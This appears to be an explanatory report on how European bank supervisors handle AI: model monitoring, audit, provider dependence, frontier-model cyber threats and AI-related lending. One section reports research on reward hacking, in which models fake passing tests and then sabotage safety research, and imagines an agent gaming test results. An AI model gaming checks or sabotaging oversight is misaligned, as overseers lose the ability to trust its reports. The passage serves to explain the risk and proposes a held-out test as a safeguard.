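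The argument for testing is good as long as new applicants resemble the old ones. Testing shows how a model behaves on the cases in the test, but much less about how it will behave in a recession or with a new type of customer, where an explanation helps more. If risk managers know that the model depends heavily on house prices, they can predict trouble before prices fall, while a circuit breaker tied to defaults will trip only after the bank has made bad loans. Machado is right that explanation gives a kind of control that testing can't fully replace. A bank without a full explanation may still have some control, though, and Machado's word "truly" is consistent with that.

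For credit scoring, the disagreement may not matter much in practice. A simpler model is usually available, and decision trees are among the easier models to interpret, at least when a bank uses one tree rather than hundreds together. An exception also requires proof that the complex model is clearly better. The paper notes a contrary view that complex models don't always predict more accurately than interpretable ones.

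### When the model stays the same and the customers change

Once the model is in use, Machado wants continuous monitoring that can detect "drift", a gradual loss of performance as conditions change. Machado says that AI models can evolve as data change, but none of the 13 workshop banks let a model keep learning after deployment. Drift at these banks is therefore more likely to come from changes in outside conditions than from changes in the model itself.

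Suppose interest rates rise and 5% of the applicants to whom the model gives a 3% risk of default now default. The model may still rank applicants correctly, with those who have the worst scores defaulting most often, but underestimate the risk for all of them. A bank that monitors only the ranking would miss this. Defaults also take months to appear, so the bank should watch for early signs, such as a change in applicants' incomes or debts.

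Revalidation is a fuller check, in which independent staff repeat the tests they ran before approval. The ECB expects banks to revalidate capital models every year, and complex machine-learning models more often if their risk calls for it. The guide also requires a bank to justify using a model that updates itself and to prevent it from making a material change automatically. The bank must also notice when a series of small updates adds up to a material change.

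Machado also asks for clear procedures for when a model behaves unexpectedly. Few of the workshop banks had an explicit fallback in case their AI failed. Many ran AI alongside their older tools, at least for a time, so they may have been able to return to those tools. But without a written procedure, they would have to decide during the failure who makes the switch and what to do with pending applications.

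### High scores on the wrong measure

Three weeks before Machado's speech, Montagner had given a different reason why initial testing isn't enough. Some AI systems engage in "reward hacking", which means they exploit a loophole to score well on a performance measure without doing the task. Such systems seem to work during testing, so Montagner wants monitoring, oversight and human accountability for as long as a system is in use.

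The evidence comes from research that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2025. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes one experiment, in which researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. A model can cheat on a programming task by, for instance, making the test report a success without solving the problem. Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in this way then misbehaved in other ways, including by sabotaging safety research.

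Little of this applies directly to a scoring model. A language model in a programming environment takes actions and can interfere with its own test, whereas the imaginary bank's model only turns an applicant's data into a number and cannot tamper with anything.

It can still rely on a flaw in the data. For example, the old loan records might include the name of a debt collector, which the bank enters only after a customer has missed payments. A model that uses this field will predict old defaults almost perfectly but do much worse with new applicants, for whom the field is always empty. Tests on old loans could miss the problem, even if those loans weren't in the training data, because their records include the same field. The monitoring in live use that Montagner recommends would reveal the problem, and good data lineage could reveal it earlier.

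Sometimes accuracy is the wrong measure. If 1% of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, a model that flags none of them is 99% accurate but useless. Another model might flag 300 payments and catch 80 of the 100 frauds. With 220 false alarms and 20 missed frauds, it is only 97.6% accurate, but any bank would prefer it. More monitoring won't help a bank that keeps measuring accuracy, because the useless model will still score 99% every month. The bank has to count how many frauds the model catches and how many honest customers it disturbs.

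Montagner's warning applies most directly to AI that works through a task in several steps. Banks already use generative AI for coding. If the imaginary bank told an AI agent to improve the scoring model's test results, the agent could do so without improving the model itself. A sensible precaution would be for the validators to run the final test on a set of loans that the agent can't see.

### What the auditors need

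Machado asks that internal audit adequately cover material risks and that auditors be able to review a model independently. At the imaginary bank, an auditor should therefore be able to take a rejected application from last year, find the version of the model that scored it, rerun that version and get the same result. The auditor should also be able to see who approved that version, what the monitoring showed at the time and what anyone did about it.

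The guide is stricter about capital models. The ECB expects the yearly audit plan to include a "deep dive" into any machine-learning model that is highly complex or updates itself, and additional audits if something unexpected happens. These audits require people with the right skills, who may be scarce. Singh and colleagues write that banks were still working to ensure adequate oversight of AI by the second and third lines, and that "further development may be needed". An auditor who relies on the developers to explain a model, and can't check their explanation, can't give the management body an independent opinion.

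## Generative AI in banks: benefits, dependence on providers and cyberattacks

In Brussels in February 2026, Montagner warned against concluding from all these demands that the safest course for a bank is to use as little AI as possible. He said, in a deliberately provocative statement, that the greatest risk for European banks may be "the innovations they fail to pursue".

### The case for adoption

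Montagner's argument is mainly about competition. Technology companies and neobanks (digital banks with few or no branches) can build new services without working around old computer systems, while established banks feel protected by their licences, branches and existing customers. A bank that falls behind may earn less, leaving it with less money to absorb a shock, and its outdated systems may be easier to attack. Those two risks make competition a concern for the ECB as a supervisor, even though its job is not to help banks win customers.

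The evidence for this argument is limited. Montagner cites an unpublished internal analysis, which found that banks that invest more in digitalisation tend to have both higher costs and higher profits. The investment may pay for itself, or profitable banks may have more money to spend on technology. Elderson gave a reason to suspect the second explanation in June 2026, when he told banks that their strong profits were an opportunity to keep investing. The analysis also covers digitalisation as a whole, so it can't show that generative AI is profitable.

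Machado wants each bank to be able to say where AI creates value, how it supports the business model and how the bank manages the risks. An unclear strategy or a vague cost-benefit analysis is a red flag for Machado, but ambition is "not a red flag".

Suppose a bank pays €1.5 million a year for an AI assistant that saves 500 employees an hour a week each. Over 45 working weeks, they save 22,500 hours, worth €1.35 million at €60 an hour, so the bank loses €150,000 even before counting the time spent checking the assistant's work. If the assistant saves each employee two hours a week, the bank gains €1.2 million on the same basis. A bank that hasn't measured the time saved doesn't know whether it is gaining or losing money. Montagner's warning could easily lead banks to buy AI tools and put off measuring their benefits, so banks need Machado's test as well.

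### Buch's view from 2024 to 2026

Buch mentioned AI only once, in passing, when she spoke at the Bundesbank in March 2024. Her subject was digitalisation in general, and whether it makes banks safer or riskier by changing how they compete. She thought the answer was unclear. A bank with few competitors earns well and may avoid risks that could make it lose that position. But it can also charge more for loans, and borrowers who pay more may take bigger risks.

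Buch was already worried about cyberattacks and about banks' dependence on a few technology providers, whose failure could harm the whole system. But she also noted that digitalisation often leads to concentration among financial firms, which could bring them higher profits and larger buffers against losses. Concentration among their suppliers doesn't have this benefit, because a cloud company's profits don't give banks a buffer.

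In the title of a September 2026 speech in Amsterdam, Buch asks whether digital innovation is a "hindrance or booster" for banks' business models. In the ECB's written overview for euro area finance ministers that November, Buch treats AI as both a driver of banks' competitiveness and a potential risk to financial stability. The opportunities are greater efficiency, better customer service and the automation of many tasks. To support the claim that the potential "can be substantial", Buch cites a World Economic Forum white paper from January 2025, not savings that supervisors have measured at banks.

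Dependence on outside providers remains a risk, but two others are new since 2024. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, make it quicker and cheaper to find and exploit weaknesses in banks' computer systems. AI companies have also been borrowing more, so their troubles could eventually affect banks.

### How a bank comes to depend on its provider

A bank can train a credit-scoring model on its own loans. But training a large language model from scratch to answer customers' questions would cost far too much, so a bank will normally buy access to one. Machado speaks of a small number of major providers, and Montagner says banks often get these models from "just a handful of major non-EU providers".

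The bank then builds on a model it can't fully inspect. It may not know which texts the provider trained it on. If the provider releases a new version, the assistant may give different answers in April to questions it answered correctly in the bank's tests in March.

The model also needs a data centre, which the provider may rent from a cloud company. Customers' questions go there, so Machado lists confidentiality among the concerns. If the bank bought the assistant from a software firm, every answer depends on three companies, and the bank may have a contract with only one of them.

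Leaving the provider gets more expensive over time. Staff write hundreds of instructions that suit this model and connect it to the customer database with the cloud company's own tools. Another model would need new instructions and new tests. Suppose switching costs €3 million, and the provider raises its yearly fee from €1 million to €1.5 million. Even if a rival still charges €1 million, the bank would need six years to recover the cost of switching, so it will probably pay the higher fee. Machado calls this "vendor lock-in".

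Dependence on a provider becomes a problem for supervisors of the whole banking system when many banks choose the same one. If 100 banks each use a different provider, and each provider has a 1% chance of a long breakdown in any year, then on average one bank a year is in trouble, and the other 99 can take over some of its business. If all 100 banks share one provider with the same 1% chance, the average is still one bank a year, but all 100 are in trouble at the same time, on average about once in 100 years.

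EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that ECB research published on 18 November found that the same technology can expose banks to shared risks even when they use it for different things. If their shared provider failed, one bank might lose its fraud alerts and another its customer service at the same time.

Montagner adds that geopolitical tensions could interrupt services from outside the EU. This is plausible, but neither Montagner nor Machado says how many supervised banks share a provider, or for which functions. The ECB should be able to find out much of this, because DORA requires banks to provide information on their contracts with technology suppliers.

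### What a bank built around one model can do

Machado's remedies mainly concern cloud services rather than the AI models that run on them. He wants banks to maintain and test fallbacks for cloud services that support critical or important functions, rely less on cloud providers' proprietary technology, and take account of the risks from chains of subcontractors. Montagner likewise wants banks to keep traditional infrastructure and back-up systems available and test them regularly.

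Whether a bank can fall back on its staff depends on the work the AI does. If it summarises contracts, the bank's lawyers can read the contracts themselves for a few days. But if it answers 10,000 customers a day, and a person would need five minutes for each, replacing it would take 833 hours of work a day, or more than 100 people working full days. A bank that has let those people go could not carry out its fallback plan.

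Elderson's example of a manual fallback is how the New York branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China responded to a ransomware attack in 2023. In such attacks, criminals block a victim's systems and demand money. The bank reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick to meet its obligations. That can work for a limited number of large trades, but hardly for 10,000 customers.

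A second model from another provider would be a better fallback for customer service. The bank could test it every week by sending it a small share of customers' questions. This costs more, and the bank has to check that the two models don't depend on the same cloud company.

Reducing the use of proprietary technology costs less at the start of a project than later. A bank starting a new project can keep its instructions, test questions and documents in formats that work with several models. The model itself may still be proprietary, but the bank could instead download one that its developer has made freely available and run it on its own computers. Nobody outside the bank could then switch the model off. However, the bank would need the hardware and the specialists, and might have to accept a less capable model.

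Controlling subcontractors is the least realistic remedy for a medium-sized bank acting alone. It can ask who the subcontractors are and refuse to use a service for anything critical, but it has little power to make a global cloud company change its suppliers. DORA's EU-level oversight of critical providers is more promising, because authorities can examine one provider for all the banks that use it. Buch also said in 2024 that supervisors should work with competition authorities, partly because of the market power of outside providers.

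Machado and Montagner both want banks to have AI under control before its use becomes systemic. Many banks already use generative AI, but the workshop banks were keeping it out of credit scoring, so there may still be time to build fallbacks before banks depend on it for their most important decisions.

### Elderson and the Mythos model

In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity abilities. The company gave access to a limited number of organisations in the United States, but not to euro area banks. In an interview on 13 May (*Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint*, ECB, 2026), Elderson called Mythos "a game-changer in cybersecurity".

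Elderson gave three reasons. The model could find and exploit weaknesses on its own, at a new speed and scale. It could combine several minor weaknesses into a serious attack, which had previously taken teams of experts several days. It could also work backwards from a patch (a software update that repairs a weakness) to find out how to attack systems not yet updated.

The last ability matters because banks don't install every patch immediately. Suppose a bank installs minor patches 30 days after their release. If attackers need three weeks to work out an attack from the patch, the bank is exposed for nine days. If they need a few hours, it is exposed for almost 30 days.

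Elderson based his remarks on the ECB's "current understanding", but a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2026) adds practical evidence. It said that large US banks with early access to Mythos were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses it had flagged. The episode also supports Montagner's point about non-EU providers. Although no euro area bank lost a service it was using, a company abroad decided who could use the best available tool for finding weaknesses.

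Elderson said that lack of access to Mythos was "not an excuse for inaction". He said banks should search for weaknesses with the AI tools they already had, and update their plans for severe disruptions, including attacks on infrastructure they rely on. They could also watch what banks with access were fixing first. This was sensible advice, though a weaker tool will probably miss some flaws that a stronger one can find.

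Elderson also told banks to fix even minor weaknesses "right away", which is harder because an update can itself cause a breakdown. In the 2024 CrowdStrike incident, which Elderson cited, a faulty update from that security company crashed computers around the world. A bank that skips its usual tests to patch faster is less exposed to cyberattacks but more likely to install a faulty update.

### From the May meeting to the action plans

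In the last week of May, the ECB brought supervised banks together to discuss what frontier models meant for them and what they should do. On 3 June, in Zurich, Elderson announced that a letter to the chief executives of all the banks would follow. He told banks' management bodies to take charge of the matter themselves and provide enough money and tools. He acknowledged that this may be harder for small and medium-sized banks, but did not accept that as a reason not to act.

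In the 7 July letter *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) asked each bank to send its joint supervisory team an action plan by 31 October, with concrete measures, resources, responsibilities and dates. On the same day, the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, published a warning about frontier models and cyberattacks.

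Buch wrote that the new models do not introduce entirely new risks but greatly increase the speed and scale of existing ones. Most of the requests are therefore familiar security work, to be done faster. In the short term, banks should:

- protect the systems that outsiders can reach through the internet first, including software from other companies;
- find and patch weaknesses faster, with enough staff to handle more updates;
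- improve their monitoring, with AI tools where these help;
- check whether their technology suppliers are ready to patch faster too.

In the longer term, banks should replace outdated systems, or add protection to those they can't replace. They should assume that attackers will get past the outer defences, and so divide their networks to keep a break-in at one point from giving access to everything else. They should also practise recovering from large attacks and share information with other banks.

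The letter is more practical about patching than the interview. Buch asks banks to set priorities and to have procedures for making repairs quickly "while maintaining operational stability". For example, a bank that can't repair 400 weaknesses at once can start with those that outsiders can reach.

It is less clear how much of this is compulsory. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, uses "requires" in its title but "requests" in its text. "Requests" is closer to the letter, which offers its specific measures "for consideration". The duties under DORA are binding in any case, and Buch reminds banks that they remain fully accountable for risks from technology services they outsource.

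To give banks time, Buch moved the deadline for the yearly IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider other adjustments case by case. This is a reasonable trade, but supervisors have to start reading the plans before they can compare them with that year's answers. In February they can check whether a bank's answers match what it promised in October.

By 9 November the ECB was assessing the plans. The joint supervisory teams are to discuss each plan with the bank and then monitor whether the bank carries it out, while the ECB compares all the plans and shares its conclusions with the banks.

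Banks' record on cybersecurity is mixed. Elderson said in June that banks had dealt with almost three-quarters of the findings from the ECB's 2024 cyber resilience stress test, which covered 109 banks. Yet the SREP findings that Walker reported still show weaknesses at most lenders. A bank can fix what one test found and still have other weaknesses. Elderson also said that no cyberattack had yet threatened the survival of a major bank. That is reassuring about past defences, but it is weak evidence that banks could withstand attackers with much better tools.

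Faster patching will not stop every attack. Elderson described criminals who used AI-generated identities to create thousands of fake customers and take out loans, which cost the bank millions. Montagner cited €4.2 billion of payment fraud across the European Economic Area in 2024, and said that manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half of fraudulent credit transfers. These figures don't show how much of the fraud involved AI. A caller with a convincing fake voice can persuade a customer to send money even if the bank's software is working perfectly. The most relevant part of Buch's letter for such cases is the request for training and awareness, which covers customers as well as staff.

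### Banks' loans to AI companies

Banks could also lose money on AI-related loans. The ECB's November overview estimates that euro area banks had about €62 billion of AI-related lending in the second quarter of 2026, or 1.2% of their total committed corporate exposures. If borrowers defaulted on a fifth of this lending and the banks recovered half of that money, the banks would lose €6.2 billion, or about 0.12% of those exposures. The sector as a whole could bear that, but a bank that had made many of the loans might suffer badly.

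The estimate covers data centres, semiconductor companies and software developers. According to the overview, it misses data centres that official statistics classify as real estate companies, as well as indirect lending, for example through special purpose vehicles. These are separate companies that a business sets up to borrow for a particular project, such as one data centre.

The €62 billion figure could also be too high. The ECB appears to have selected borrowers by industry, so a company that writes ordinary accounting software could count as AI-related. The true figure may therefore be higher or lower.

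Buch is more concerned about banks' indirect exposure to AI companies, which also borrow from private credit funds. These funds lend investors' money outside the banking system, and banks in turn lend to them. The overview describes euro area financial institutions' exposures to private credit as relatively small and concentrated in the largest institutions, but warns that banks "would not be immune" if trouble began elsewhere, because they have close ties to other financial firms and depend on market conditions.

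Loan figures also don't measure the risk banks face as customers of AI companies. If an AI company ran out of money, a bank that had never lent to it could still lose the assistant it uses to answer its own customers.
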